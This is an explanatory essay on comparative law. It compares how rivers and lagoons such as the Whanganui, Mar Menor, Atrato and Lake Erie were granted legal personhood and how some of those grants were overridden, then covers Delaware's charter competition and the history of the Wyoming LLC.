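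Spain's law on the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon near Murcia, borrows wording from the Colombian court's ruling on the Atrato. Pollution from farms had led to mass deaths of fish in the lagoon, and more than 600,000 people signed a petition that put a bill before parliament. The bill became Law 19/2022. Article 2 gives the lagoon rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and, where appropriate, restoration, which are the Atrato's four rights in the same order. The Colombian court had made the state and the local ethnic communities responsible for these rights, and the Spanish law makes governments and shore residents responsible. Two drafters would be very unlikely to write such similar sentences independently. The law also creates official guardians, as in New Zealand, and lets anyone sue on the lagoon's behalf, as in Ecuador.

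Other jurisdictions copied the guardian from New Zealand's law but not the transfer of property. Both New Zealand grants transferred land to the new legal person because the parties had been arguing about land. The Atrato and the Mar Menor have rights and representatives but did not acquire title to anything, and their grants became a way to sue polluters rather than to hold property.

### Originators, imitators and resisters

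Comparative lawyers have traditionally assumed that legal ideas start in a few powerful countries, such as France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and that others copy them. Rights of nature do not fit this pattern very well, and one newer scheme sorts legal systems into three groups according to what they did with the idea:

- **Originators** ("poietic" systems, from the Greek for making) created the basic structure of a new subject, its rights and a representative. These are Ecuador, Bolivia and New Zealand.
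- **Imitators** ("mimetic" systems) reproduced that structure with local changes. They include Colombia, India, Bangladesh, Uganda, Panama and Canada.
- **Resisters** rejected it, usually because they thought that existing environmental law was adequate or that only beings capable of responsibility should have rights. Most of western Europe belongs here.

India does not fit the scheme easily. The Ganges ruling has the structure of subject, rights and representative, but so does the law of Hindu idols, which is much older than any right of nature. Any legal person that cannot speak needs somebody to represent it, so the shared structure is weak evidence of copying. Indian judges have also continued to rely on their own tradition. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Initiative Index*, the Madras High Court recognised the Thamirabarani river as a person in July 2026 on the basis that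 "She is a deity". Indian judges imitated New Zealand in the glacier ruling, but reached the central idea independently.

Spain complicates the third group because it belonged with the resisters until 2022, when a single campaign moved it to the imitators. *European Rights of Nature Initiatives*, a post on the IACL-AIDC Blog for constitutional lawyers, pointed to a database with 46 initiatives in Europe by February 2022, months before the Spanish law passed. Most of Europe had campaigns for these laws but parliaments that had not passed them, which makes it hard to treat Spain as an exception that supports the rule, as the scheme does. "Resister" reasonably describes a parliament's record up to a certain date, but it is little help in predicting what a country will do next.

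The scheme also leaves Tamaqua out of the originators because local ordinances have little legal weight, but such ordinances can still influence other jurisdictions. CELDF's *State of Rights of Nature Report* overstates CELDF's role in saying that its work "kicked-off" the global movement. CELDF has an interest in saying so, and the claim does not apply to New Zealand or the Ganges, but the drafting history mostly supports it for Ecuador and the countries that copied Ecuador.

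### Whether Indigenous peoples wanted these laws

Soliev and colleagues studied the rights of nature using 78 academic articles published between 2012 and 2022, 50 of which they analysed in depth. They conclude that Indigenous peoples "are not necessarily advocating actors", and that Indigenous scepticism sometimes slowed adoption. Advocates, by contrast, often present the rights of nature as an Indigenous idea that states have finally accepted.

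In Ecuador, Indigenous representatives worried that rights for nature would conflict with their own long-standing political demands, and according to one account, the idea seemed "abstract, academic, and even lyrical". They most wanted a right to refuse mining and drilling on their territories. They supported rights of nature directly only after losing that argument, as another way of restraining the state. The final constitution gives them no veto and leaves control of minerals with the government.

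Te Urewera caused frustration for a different reason. Tūhoe claims were about the loss of land, not environmental damage, as the forest's former status as a national park had kept it in good condition. The geographer Brad Coombes has called the grant an "act of misrecognition", because personhood for the forest ruled out returning the land to its former owners. The Whanganui tribes were more united in favour of their settlement.

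Indigenous groups often campaign for these laws, but an outsider can't assume that a particular group wants one. In *Comparative analysis of Rights of Nature (RoN) case studies worldwide*, Kahui, Armstrong and Aanesen (2024) compared 14 cases and found that local communities and Indigenous peoples had a strong role in advocacy. This finding is compatible with Soliev and colleagues' study, although it seems to contradict it. In Soliev and colleagues' tally, Indigenous rights activists are the advocates that articles mention most often, with 38 of 150 mentions, ahead of environmental activists with 26. Kauffman found that Indigenous peoples had begun 57 of the 353 initiatives in his count, about one in six.

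The evidence for this has gaps. Soliev and colleagues reviewed only English-language articles, and they note that researchers rarely report on opponents of any kind. The evidence from India is particularly thin. Soliev told Mongabay that some people interviewed there felt that legal rights undermined the worship of the Ganges as a goddess, but according to the review, none of the Indian case studies it covered used interviews.

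### How many grants there are

In April 2026, the home page of the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor listed 599 initiatives in 56 countries. In June, Cepeda-Hanley's *Pacha Mama vs the State* put the total at over 600 and noted that Ecuador was still the only country with rights of nature in its national constitution.

The Monitor's 600 entries include drafts, failed bills and lost court cases as well as laws, and many have nothing to do with legal personhood. They also include laws against ecocide (severe environmental destruction), statements by civil society groups, and companies that have given nature a seat on the board. One entry is an unsuccessful petition to have an Ecuadorian cloud forest recognised as co-author of a song.

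IABR's *Publicatie van de Rights of Nature Map*, an announcement from Rotterdam's architecture biennale, reports 495 rights-of-nature initiatives in 40 countries and territories between 2006 and 2024, based on the Monitor's data. This is probably the best recent total for rights of nature alone, although it too counts initiatives whether or not they succeeded.

Kauffman's count from August 2023 is still the most useful source for successful grants and a breakdown by type. It covers 353 initiatives, of which 229 had been approved, in 24 countries and 26 international documents, 56 were pending, and 68 had failed or been struck down. Court rulings and local laws made up almost two-thirds of the total, and American local laws and Ecuadorian rulings accounted for 42%.

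Rivers and other aquatic ecosystems were the subject of about 18% of the 409 initiatives in the first edition of *Putting the Rights of Nature on the Map*, while two-thirds covered nature as a whole. Legal personhood is a narrower category than rights of nature, because the Monitor applies that label only if a text explicitly grants the status. Ecuador's constitution, for example, gives nature rights without calling it a person.

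It is also hard to tell how fast the idea is spreading. Kauffman describes the growth as exponential, and his total doubled between 2011 and 2016 and again by 2021. But new initiatives per year in his data peaked at 41 in 2019 and fell to 27 in 2022. Some of this decline may reflect recording delays, since the Monitor's researchers keep adding older cases they had missed.

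## Where river personhood took effect and where it was cancelled

Grants of legal personhood to natural features have had different results, which a running total of initiatives doesn't show. Some features now have institutions that meet, hold money and take part in official decisions. Others still have their legal status, but the damage that prompted it has continued. In several places, a higher court or legislature cancelled the grant within two years.

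### The Whanganui's guardians, strategy group and fund

New Zealand built the most complete set of institutions. Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, a two-member office called Te Pou Tupua acts in the river's name. The Māori tribes (iwi) with interests in the river nominate one member, and the Minister for the Environment nominates the other for the Crown. Each side must tell the other whom it is considering and invite comment, and the two sides then make both appointments jointly. The first guardians were Tariana Turia, a former member of parliament, and Turama Hawira, an educator. Waatea News reported their three-year appointments in *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017). A later announcement, Scoop's *Appointment Of New Te Pou Tupua Welcomed*, lists eight iwi that share in the decision.

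The guardians have more power over the riverbed than over the water. They act as landowner for the parts of the bed that the Crown gave up, except where those were national park, reserve or conservation area, which the previous managers still run. Anyone who wants to use the bed may need the guardians' consent, and nobody can sell or mortgage it. A farmer or power company does not need their consent to take or dam the water or discharge into it. The authority deciding on the permit may treat the guardians as an affected party, which lets them be heard but not veto the permit.

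Most of the Act's influence comes through decisions that officials make under other statutes. Under some, they must "recognise and provide for" the river's status, and under others they must "have particular regard to" it. They keep their discretion, but any written decision must explain how they met the requirement. New Zealand planning authorities normally disregard a project's effects on anyone who has agreed to it in writing. As a safeguard against weak guardians, they must still consider the effects on the river when the guardians have agreed.

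A separate group of up to 17 people, Te Kōpuka, writes a strategy for the river. Its members come from iwi, local councils, the conservation department, environmental groups, tourism, farming and Genesis Energy, which diverts water from the headwaters to generate electricity. Officials must have particular regard to the strategy but do not have to adopt it. The councils cannot dissolve the group without the written agreement of everyone else who appoints its members.

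The river also has its own money. A government summary, Te Arawhiti's *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, describes a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health and a further $430,000 towards setting up Te Kōpuka and writing the strategy. The guardians award competitive grants from the fund after consulting three advisers. They must spend the Crown's original contribution this way, but they may use the income from it for their own running costs, which makes them less dependent on a minister's annual budget. Separately from the river's fund, the settlement gave the iwi $80 million in redress for the Crown's past conduct, according to Whanganui District Council's *Te Awa Tupua*.

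Later parliaments have left the arrangement in place. In 2025, the New Zealand Parliament passed a Māori claims settlement with a section providing that it does not override the river's Act. The institutions clearly function, but that is not evidence that the water is any cleaner.

### The Mar Menor's three bodies

Spain's arrangements for the Mar Menor lagoon are newer and more crowded. *Ley 19/2022* (BOE, 2022), the law that made the lagoon a legal person, divides the work among three bodies:

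- **The Committee of Representatives** proposes restoration measures and checks whether others respect the lagoon's rights. It has 13 members: three from the national government, three from the region of Murcia and seven local citizens.
- **The Monitoring Commission**, whose members have the title of guardians, reports on how well the law is working. Eight come from nearby towns, and eleven represent groups such as farmers, fishers, unions and environmentalists.
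- **The Scientific Committee** advises the other two and chooses indicators of the lagoon's condition.

The law allowed three months for the guardians' commission to form. The government took more than two years to issue the detailed rules, which it did in February 2025 through *Real Decreto 90/2025* (BOE, 2025). One of the eight town councils, the Ayuntamiento de San Pedro del Pinatar (2025), was still naming its commission member in late March.

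Under the decree, the Committee of Representatives can act only with the votes of at least four of its seven citizens and the entire three-member delegation of one of the two governments. These seven votes are a bare majority of the 13 members. Neither the citizens nor the officials can therefore act alone, and one dissenter in each government's delegation can block a proposal that the other 11 members support.

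The presidents of the three bodies jointly represent the lagoon. They can obtain a tax number in its name, sign contracts and hire staff. The members serve unpaid, and the decree guarantees them no budget, so funding has to come from grants, donations and any income from their activities.

The law lets anyone sue in the lagoon's name, so people who find the committees too slow can bypass them. Claimants who win recover their legal costs, and they do not have to post security when they ask for an urgent order.

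The first years have been difficult for the Mar Menor's guardians. Murcia Today's *Resignations shake newly formed Mar Menor oversight committee* reports that the Committee of Representatives lost its president, Teresa Vicente, and its secretary within months of starting work. Vicente, a law professor, had led the campaign for the law. In October 2026 the lagoon's representatives were again asking public authorities for information about water management, according to El Latido's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones* (2026). The guardianship is presumably not yet well established if they have to keep asking.

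The representatives also opposed changes to Murcia's own law protecting the lagoon. *El PP debate rebajar las sanciones del Mar Menor* (Calvo and Almagro, 2026) reports that the regional parliament was debating lower penalties for polluters, although the governing People's Party insisted that everything already prohibited would remain so. Murcia cannot repeal the lagoon's personhood, which national law grants, but it can weaken the regional rules that make pollution expensive.

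Most of the restoration money comes from a national recovery plan, which the environment ministry, MITECO (2026), put at €675 million. Government agencies manage it, not the lagoon's representatives. Piñero (2026) found in *Mar Menor* that by December 2026 the state had carried out about a quarter of the plan and the independent evaluation was just beginning. Any recovery would be hard to attribute to legal personhood, because the plan could have gone ahead without it.

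### Why the Mar Menor law survived in court

Fifty-two members of parliament from the right-wing party Vox challenged the law soon after it passed. Spain's Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in November 2024 by seven votes to five. Its judgment, *Sentencia 142/2024*, deals with the same kinds of objection that defeated grants in other countries.

One objection concerned the division of powers between the national parliament, which may pass basic environmental legislation, and the regions, which manage the environment. Vox argued that a law about a single lagoon could not be "basic". The court pointed out that it had already upheld national laws on individual national parks and on species found only in the Canary Islands.

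Vox also argued that rights belong only to human beings, who alone have dignity, and to groups of human beings. The majority replied that legal personality is different from human personality, and that a statute can confer only legal personality. Juristic persons could already go to court in Spain. The constitution requires public authorities to protect the environment but does not specify how, so parliament was free to choose this method. The court took no view on whether it would work.

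The objection about vagueness was harder to answer, because the lagoon's right to "exist as an ecosystem" gives a farmer little guidance on which fertiliser to use. The court answered that the law does not itself punish anyone. It refers to existing criminal, civil and environmental law, which determines whether a particular act is illegal. For the same reason, the judges rejected the complaint that the law created offences without defining them.

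This defence succeeded by presenting the law as modest. The government's lawyer called one of the law's main enforcement provisions "merely programmatic" and another a "rhetorical reminder". The court remarked that a law can be superfluous and still be constitutional. If a judge takes the same view in a pollution case, the lagoon's rights may add little to Spain's existing environmental rules, apart from letting more people sue.

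The five dissenting judges thought the law took over regional powers and left the new legal person badly defined. They had a point about the definition. The government's lawyer told the court that the lagoon was obviously a public-law body, but the court noted that the law did not specify this. Three months later, the decree put the lagoon's contracts and accounts under private law. Plaza Martín (2025) argues in *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor* that the law has created new problems, only some of which the court examined.

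### Little change on the Atrato and the Turag

The most detailed recent evidence on weak implementation is the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Case study report on rights of rivers in practice* (Rodríguez-Blásquez, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which compares Colombia's Atrato with Bangladesh's Turag. It draws on academic papers, policy documents and media reports in English, and on interviews with six people in Bangladesh and five in Colombia in September and October 2025, including officials, NGO staff and Atrato guardians. The interviewees were hand-picked and too few to represent either country, and some of the figures below come from a single interview. The report is stronger evidence of how the institutions work than of their effect on the rivers.

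The Atrato's guardians are energetic but have hardly any resources. Colombia's Constitutional Court first wanted one guardian from the state and one from the communities along the river. The communities objected that no single person could represent the whole basin, and now 14 guardians from seven community organisations work alongside the environment ministry. Interviewees thought this arrangement had given communities a real voice and had persuaded some officials to hold meetings in the basin and plan around local farming and cultural calendars.

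But the community guardians have no budget of their own and depend on the state for travel and other support. More than 30 public bodies share responsibility for carrying out the ruling, with no clear leader. Interviewees said some of these bodies took up to two years to be formally notified of the ruling and begin acting on it. The clean-up plan dates from 2019 and runs to 2040, but officials had to revise it in 2025 because it was too ambitious to carry out.

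Illegal gold mining has meanwhile got worse. One interviewee estimated that it had spread by about 50,000 hectares since the ruling. The restoration projects that interviewees described cover about 7,300 hectares, and most of that work is still under way. The price of gold has risen steeply since 2016, so mining might have expanded even faster without the ruling. Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues could not check this because they had no comparable river without legal rights.

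In Bangladesh, the High Court made an existing agency, the National River Conservation Commission, the guardian of all the country's rivers, which number about 1,400. In 2022 the commission had 48 officers and an annual budget of about US$400,000, or less than $300 per river. It can write to other agencies about illegal building or pollution, but it has no legal power to evict anyone or cancel an industrial permit.

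The commission is also vulnerable to pressure. After a survey that cost nearly seven times its annual budget, it compiled the names of 37,000 people and businesses occupying riverbanks illegally, then decided not to publish them. A 2020 draft law would have strengthened the commission by requiring other agencies to get its permission for river projects, but the draft had made no progress by May 2026.

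The Turag ruling also lost much of its force on appeal. The High Court had issued 17 directives that would have given the rivers' legal personhood some effect, including one that would have barred river grabbers from bank loans and public office. The rivers are still legal persons, but in 2020, after one of the industrial companies in the case appealed, a higher court made the directives non-binding.

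### The stay of the Ganges ruling

The Turag appeal was a partial override. An override occurs when a higher court, legislature or level of government cancels a grant. It can be a judgment against the grant, a temporary order that suspends it, or a new law that removes the power to make such grants. These forms differ in their legal grounds and in the remedy open to supporters.

India's Supreme Court suspended the Ganges and Yamuna ruling on 7 July 2017, less than four months after the High Court of Uttarakhand issued it. Uttarakhand's state government had requested the suspension. The High Court had appointed officials of that government to represent the rivers, including the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, and the advocate general, its chief lawyer.

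Uttarakhand's government argued that the state's High Court had exceeded its powers. The Ganges flows through several Indian states and then into Bangladesh, but the court had made Uttarakhand's officials responsible for all of it. Under India's constitution, the national government can take charge of rivers that cross state borders. If the chief secretary of Uttarakhand had tried to stop pollution in Bihar, officials there would have had no reason to obey.

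The other worry was liability. If a river is a legal person with duties as well as rights, people whose homes it floods might be able to sue it. The river has no money, so they would sue whoever represents it. The state asked whether flood victims could claim damages from the chief secretary and whether the government would have to pay. *Representing Rights of Nature* (May, Bruce and colleagues, 2024) also traces the liability problem to the court's failure to consider that the river crosses borders.

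The fear was understandable, because the High Court had compared the officials to parents without setting out what they would be liable for. Still, courts do not normally hold a person responsible for a natural event. New Zealand's parliament addressed liability in the Whanganui Act, under which the guardians are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. The Act also excludes certain liabilities that the river would otherwise have as owner of the bed, while the Crown keeps others. A legislature can write such rules in advance more easily than a court can while deciding a case about illegal building.

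The Supreme Court stayed the Ganges ruling without finally deciding whether a river can be a legal person, and other Indian courts have continued to recognise natural features as persons. Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues still described the ruling as stayed in June 2026, nearly nine years later, so the temporary order has had the same practical effect as a reversal.

### Toledo's Lake Erie Bill of Rights

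In August 2014, toxins from an algal bloom in Lake Erie left about half a million people in and around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for three days. The algae feed on fertiliser and manure that wash off farmland, mostly outside the city. Campaigners proposed an amendment to the city charter, the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, and 61% of voters in a special election in February 2019 supported it.

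The amendment gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". Unlike Spain's later law, it set its own penalties. Companies and governments that violated the lake's rights would be strictly liable for the harm, so a claimant would not have to prove carelessness. They would also face the maximum fine that state law allowed. State and federal permits that conflicted with those rights would be invalid in Toledo. The city or any resident could enforce the amendment in the county's court of common pleas.

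A farming business, Drewes Farms Partnership, sued the day after the vote, and the state of Ohio joined the case on its side. In February 2020 a federal judge, Jack Zouhary, struck down the whole amendment on two grounds.

The first ground was vagueness. Under the due process clause of the US Constitution, a law that punishes people must make clear what it forbids. Zouhary found no standard in the text that a farmer could use to judge how much fertiliser would violate the lake's right to flourish, or that a jury could use to decide a case. The Mar Menor's rights are hardly more precise, but Spain's law left punishment to other statutes that define their offences, whereas Toledo attached fines and strict liability directly to the broad right. Toledo could have avoided the vagueness with better drafting, for instance by setting a limit on phosphorus.

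The second ground was that Toledo lacked the power to enact the amendment. Ohio cities can govern their local affairs but cannot invalidate state law, and the amendment claimed authority over conduct far outside Toledo. "Lake Erie is not a pond in Toledo," Zouhary wrote. The lake borders four American states and Canada. Any redraft that solved this problem would also have put most of the farms beyond the law's reach. Zouhary suggested that the city could regulate pollution within its own limits, and cited an ordinance in Madison, Wisconsin, that restricted fertilisers containing phosphorus.

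In July 2019, before the judgment, Ohio's legislature added a provision to the state budget that denies nature and ecosystems standing in any court of common pleas and forbids anyone to sue there on their behalf. The amendment was to be enforced in those courts, so even if Toledo had won the federal case, its residents would have had nowhere in the state system to bring a claim. Putting the provision in a long budget bill also meant that legislators never had to vote on rights of nature separately.

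### Florida's ban and the Orange County lawsuit

Florida's legislature blocked local grants of rights to nature before any had caused much trouble. Campaigners in several counties were working on ballot measures when Governor Ron DeSantis signed the Clean Waterways Act on 30 June 2020. Under the act, local governments may not give legal rights to rivers, lakes, animals, plants or anything else in nature. Like the state laws that blocked local smoking rules, it binds counties and cities but not the state legislature, which could still give rights to a river.

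That November, 89% of voters in Orange County, which includes Orlando, still approved a charter amendment that gave the county's waters the right to exist, to flow and to be free of pollution. In 2021 a lawsuit named Lake Mary Jane, four other bodies of water and the campaigner Chuck O'Neal as plaintiffs. It sought to stop a housing development of about 1,900 acres that would have filled in wetlands and streams.

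A state judge dismissed the case in July 2022 because the Clean Waterways Act had preempted the charter amendment. She did not need to decide whether the amendment was too vague or whether the development would harm the lake. An express ban is the simplest ground for dismissal because a court only has to compare two texts, and the size of the local majority makes no difference. Supporters can overcome the ban only by persuading the state legislature to lift it or by amending the state constitution.

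Idaho and Utah have since passed broader laws that deny personhood to both natural features and AI. May and colleagues list speed and closeness to the community among the advantages of local ordinances, but warn that other levels of government can easily supplant them. The American cases support this warning. They also suggest that a local grant can leave its supporters worse off, because Ohio's provision applies to every ecosystem in the state, not just the one Toledo wanted to protect.

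### What the surviving grants have in common

| Grant | Source of authority | Who acts for it | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whanganui | National statute | Two guardians | NZ$30 million fund | In force, with working institutions |
| Mar Menor | National statute | Three bodies, or anyone in court | Grants and donations | In force, with disputed institutions |
| Atrato | Constitutional Court | Environment ministry and 14 community guardians | None under the community guardians' control | In force, with little improvement |
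| Turag | High Court | River commission | About US$400,000 a year for all rivers | In force, but directives non-binding |
| Ganges | High Court of one state | Three officials | None of its own | Stayed |
| Lake Erie | City charter | The city or any resident | None of its own | Struck down |
| Orange County waters | County charter | Public bodies or any citizen | None of its own | Preempted |

The two grants with the strongest institutions, those for the Whanganui and the Mar Menor, both come from national legislation. The Whanganui also has named guardians, secure funding and a settlement that the government negotiated with the people most affected. A grant can have strong institutions without all four, since the Mar Menor has no secure funding and its law came from a petition that one party then fought in court. Named guardians do not guarantee strong institutions, as the Turag and the Ganges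 had them too.

Ecuador is a more serious exception. Its courts have enforced the rights of nature many times, although the constitution provides no guardian or fund for nature and the country's Indigenous organisations did not negotiate these rights as a settlement of their claims. In 2021 the Constitutional Court used the rights to block mining in Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest where a state mining company already held exploration permits.

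Survival and practical effect are best treated as separate outcomes. Survival depends mainly on whether a higher authority can cancel the grant. No authority in Ecuador ranks above its constitution. Rulings of Colombia's Constitutional Court cannot ordinarily be appealed, so the Atrato has kept its rights for ten years without a statute. The Ganges ruling, the Toledo amendment and the Orange County amendment were all subject to higher authorities that opposed them.

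The practical effect of river personhood depends largely on money and the guardian's independence. Bangladesh's river commission is part of the government whose agencies it is supposed to restrain, while the Atrato's community guardians are independent but have no funds. Ecuador manages without a guardian because anyone can sue and judges are willing to issue orders against the state. This comparison may overstate the importance of institutional design, because a government willing to negotiate for years and then set aside $30 million probably cares more about a river than one that has guardianship forced on it by a court.

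How much a grant takes from other people also matters. The Whanganui Act preserved existing permits, private property and rights to water, and Spain's law created no new offences. Neither gave powerful opponents as much reason to fight as Toledo's amendment, which would have invalidated permits and made farms strictly liable. Ecuador's court took something valuable from a mining company, but it could rely on the constitution, whereas Toledo had only a city charter.

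## Competition for company registrations and the Wyoming LLC

A government that offers an attractive kind of company can collect fees from founders who never visit, but recognising a river as a legal person brings in no such income. The rivalry between governments for these fees is called charter competition, after the charters that legislatures once issued to individual companies.

In the United States this rivalry depends on the internal affairs rule, under which the law of the state where a company registers governs its internal organisation, such as the duties of its directors. A manufacturer in Ohio can adopt Delaware's rules on these matters by filing papers there, but Ohio's employment and pollution laws still apply to its factory.

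Hamill's *The Story of LLCs* traces modern competition for company registrations to New Jersey, which passed a permissive company law in the late nineteenth century to suit the managers of very large corporations. Other states copied the law to attract fees. New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, and many companies moved to Delaware, which has kept its lead ever since. Four presidential administrations supported proposals to bring company law under federal control, but all the proposals failed.

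### How much Delaware earns

Delaware had 2,287,728 registered businesses at the end of 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. That is more than two for each of the state's roughly one million residents. About 1.65 million of the businesses were limited liability companies (LLCs), a flexible form of company whose owners are not personally liable for its debts.

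These businesses pay Delaware every year whether or not they have an office there. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, the division collected $2,050 million, mostly from annual taxes on corporations, LLCs and partnerships. DEFAC (2026), the committee that forecasts the state's revenue, puts net receipts to Delaware's general fund that year at $6,694 million, so the division's share was about 31%.

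Other estimates range from 27% (Spotlight Delaware, 2026) to "more than a third" (Bouthier, *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy*, 2026). The lower figure seems to leave out filing fees. The higher one probably includes unclaimed property, such as uncashed cheques, which goes to the state of incorporation if the company holding it has no address for the owner. Adding that income brings the share to about 37%. Local lawyers also earn fees from disputes in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court.

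The same $2 billion would be about 1% of California's general fund. A small state gains more from registrations relative to its size, and its dependence on them also reassures companies. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 1985 that businesses trust Delaware to keep its law up to date because the state could not easily replace the money.

Much of the harm from a bad Delaware rule would fall on people outside the state. Most of the shareholders, lenders and customers of Delaware companies live elsewhere and cannot vote in Delaware elections. For example, Delaware does not require an LLC to name its owners when it registers, which can make it harder for creditors and investigators in other states to identify them.

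Delaware can also raise its prices. A 2026 law raised the annual tax on an LLC from $300 to $400, the first increase since 2014, according to Delaware House Democrats' *Harris introduces legislation to modernize Delaware's corporate fee structure* (2026). In DEFAC's *Background Detail for the Preparation of the June 2026 General Fund Revenue* (2026), forecasters raised their estimate of the next year's revenue from LLCs and partnerships by 24%, from $575.0 million to $712.6 million. They evidently expected most of these businesses to stay and pay the higher tax. WHYY's *Legislation raising dozens of fees on businesses* reports that the governor was relying on spending cuts and fee increases to close a $500 million deficit, so owners in other states were helping Delaware avoid raising taxes on its residents.

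### Whether competition improves company law

William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, made the best-known case against charter competition in 1974. He argued that because managers usually decide where a company registers, a state that wants their business will relax the duties managers owe to shareholders, and other states will have to match it. Cary called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

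Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the investors. If a state's law let managers enrich themselves, people would pay less for shares in companies registered there. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and their low share prices would attract takeover bids from buyers who could replace the managers. Managers would then have good reason to choose a state whose law protected shareholders.

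Some studies of share prices support Winter. Romano found that prices tended to rise when companies announced a move to another state, usually Delaware. Robert Daines reported in 2001 that between 1981 and 1996 Delaware companies were worth more, relative to their assets, than similar companies registered elsewhere. Neither result is very secure. Companies often move as part of a larger plan, such as a public share offering, which could itself raise the price. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the Delaware premium Daines reported existed only among smaller companies and disappeared after 1996.

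The best evidence for Cary's view comes from takeover law. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2003 that states with more laws against hostile takeovers kept more of their own companies and attracted more from elsewhere. These laws protect managers' jobs, often at the expense of shareholders who wanted to sell to the bidder.

Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubted in 2002 that states were really competing for company registrations, because only Delaware earned enough from them to compete seriously. Delaware has since faced more pressure. In early 2024 its Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) describes how companies then moved their registrations to other states. Delaware's legislature responded in 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which protects certain transactions from legal challenge if the company follows approved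 procedures, and limits shareholders' access to company records. Spotlight Delaware reports that the secretary of state credits the bill and the state's marketing with calming fears about Delaware.

New registrations rose by 15% that year, but the increase does not show whether the bill was good law. About 70% of the new registrations were LLCs, which the changes to corporation law did not directly affect, and the people choosing Delaware were mostly founders and managers. Cary's supporters can interpret the bill as reducing shareholders' rights because managers had threatened to leave, while Winter's supporters can interpret it as removing uncertainty.

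Delaware law has probably not cost shareholders much, and any benefit to them seems small. Share prices are a poor guide to its effects on creditors, employees and tax authorities. This gap in the evidence matters more for LLCs because most have no publicly traded shares and so largely lack the market check that Winter relied on.

### A statute for one oil company

Advisers to the Hamilton Brothers Oil Company, an independent oil explorer based in Denver, wrote the first American LLC statute. The company wanted to combine the advantages of a corporation and a partnership. A corporation protected its owners from its debts, but the government usually taxed its profits twice, once when the corporation earned them and again when shareholders received dividends. A partnership's profits were taxed only once, and partners could deduct its losses from their other income. The deduction was valuable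 to investors in oil exploration, which loses money at first. But at least one partner had to be personally liable for the partnership's debts.

Hamilton Brothers had been using the *limitada*, a Panamanian company form that offered limited liability and that American tax officials treated as a partnership. But Panamanian law restricted how much capital a *limitada* could have and who could own it, and Hamilton Brothers' lawyers were unsure whether American courts would respect its limited liability. Frank Burke, one of the company's advisers, therefore drafted a statute for an American equivalent.

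The company's advisers first sought an LLC law in Alaska, in 1975 and 1976. Hamill (1998), in *The Origins Behind the Limited Liability Company*, found that legislators there compared the fees the state might earn with Delaware's, so charter competition was part of the LLC's appeal from the start. Both bills failed. Bishop, in *Through the looking glass*, attributes the failures to doubts about how the new companies would be taxed, but Hamill, who used the drafters' letters and memos, concludes that the reasons were political and unrelated to the proposal. Hamill's account is more convincing, because the 1976 bill passed Alaska's senate by 14 votes to 4 and then ran out of time in a house committee. The advisers took an identical bill to Wyoming, which enacted it on 4 March 1977, apparently without opposition.

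### Eleven years of waiting

Wyoming could create the new legal person but could not decide how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, would tax it. IRS regulations listed four typical features of a corporation:

- limited liability for the owners
- a life that continues when an owner leaves
- ownership shares that are freely transferable
- centralised management

The IRS taxed an unincorporated business as a corporation if it had at least three of these features. Burke had drafted the statute so that an LLC would lack two of them. No member could transfer a full interest unless all the others agreed. If a member died, retired or went bankrupt, the company dissolved unless all the remaining members voted to continue it.

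Hamilton Brothers asked the IRS for a ruling in May 1977 and received a favourable one in November 1980, but other businesses could not rely on it. At about the same time, the IRS proposed a regulation that would have taxed every business with limited liability as a corporation. More than 60 comments criticised the proposal. Most came from large firms and bar associations that were worried about leasing trusts and foreign investments, not the Wyoming LLC. The IRS withdrew the proposal in 1983 and spent another five years studying the question.

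Florida was the only state to copy Wyoming during this time. It passed its statute in 1982, presumably to attract capital. Fewer than 100 businesses formed LLCs before 1988.

On 2 September 1988, the IRS published Revenue Ruling 88-76, which confirmed that it would tax a Wyoming LLC as a partnership despite its limited liability. Unlike the 1980 ruling, any taxpayer could rely on this one. The remaining 48 states adopted the form within eight years:

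| Year | States adopting an LLC statute | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1 (Wyoming) | 1 |
| 1982 | 1 (Florida) | 2 |
| 1990 | 2 (Colorado and Kansas) | 4 |
| 1991 | 4 (Nevada, Texas, Utah and Virginia) | 8 |
| 1992 | 10, including Delaware | 18 |
| 1993 | 18 | 36 |
| 1994 | 11, including California and New York | 47 |
| 1995 | 1 (Massachusetts) | 48 |
| 1996 | 2 (Hawaii and Vermont) | 50 |

The District of Columbia also adopted the LLC in 1994. Businesses took up the form just as eagerly. Hamill's research team telephoned state filing offices and estimated that the number of new LLCs rose from about 1,700 in 1991 to 23,000 in 1993 and 115,000 in 1995. These figures are probably somewhat high because they include companies that never did any business, but tax returns show the same steep rise.

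### How the tax ruling set the pace

The sequence of dates strongly suggests that the federal ruling mattered more than Wyoming's statute. The statute's text was available to every legislature for eleven years, but only one copied it. The states' behaviour after 1988 also fits this explanation, because early drafters worried about departing from the wording that the IRS had approved. In 1990 a Virginia lawyer wrote to colleagues that requiring unanimous consent to transfers would be inflexible, but that the IRS was sure to accept it. The legal scholar Ribstein suggested that tax and regulatory restrictions on limited liability had held back new business forms.

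No state passed an LLC statute in 1989, so the ruling alone was not enough. Hamill points to inexperience with the form and to doubts about whether one state's courts would respect the limited liability of another state's LLC. Those doubts would have faded as more states adopted the form. Demand had also changed, because the Tax Reform Act of 1986 had made corporations more expensive for profitable businesses, many of which now wanted partnership taxation.

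The same Act, along with a 1987 law on publicly traded partnerships, also closed off the tax shelters that had worried the IRS. The IRS may have been willing to approve the LLC only because Congress had already removed the main danger to federal revenue. If so, federal authorities determined how quickly the LLC spread through a series of decisions that ended with the 1988 ruling.

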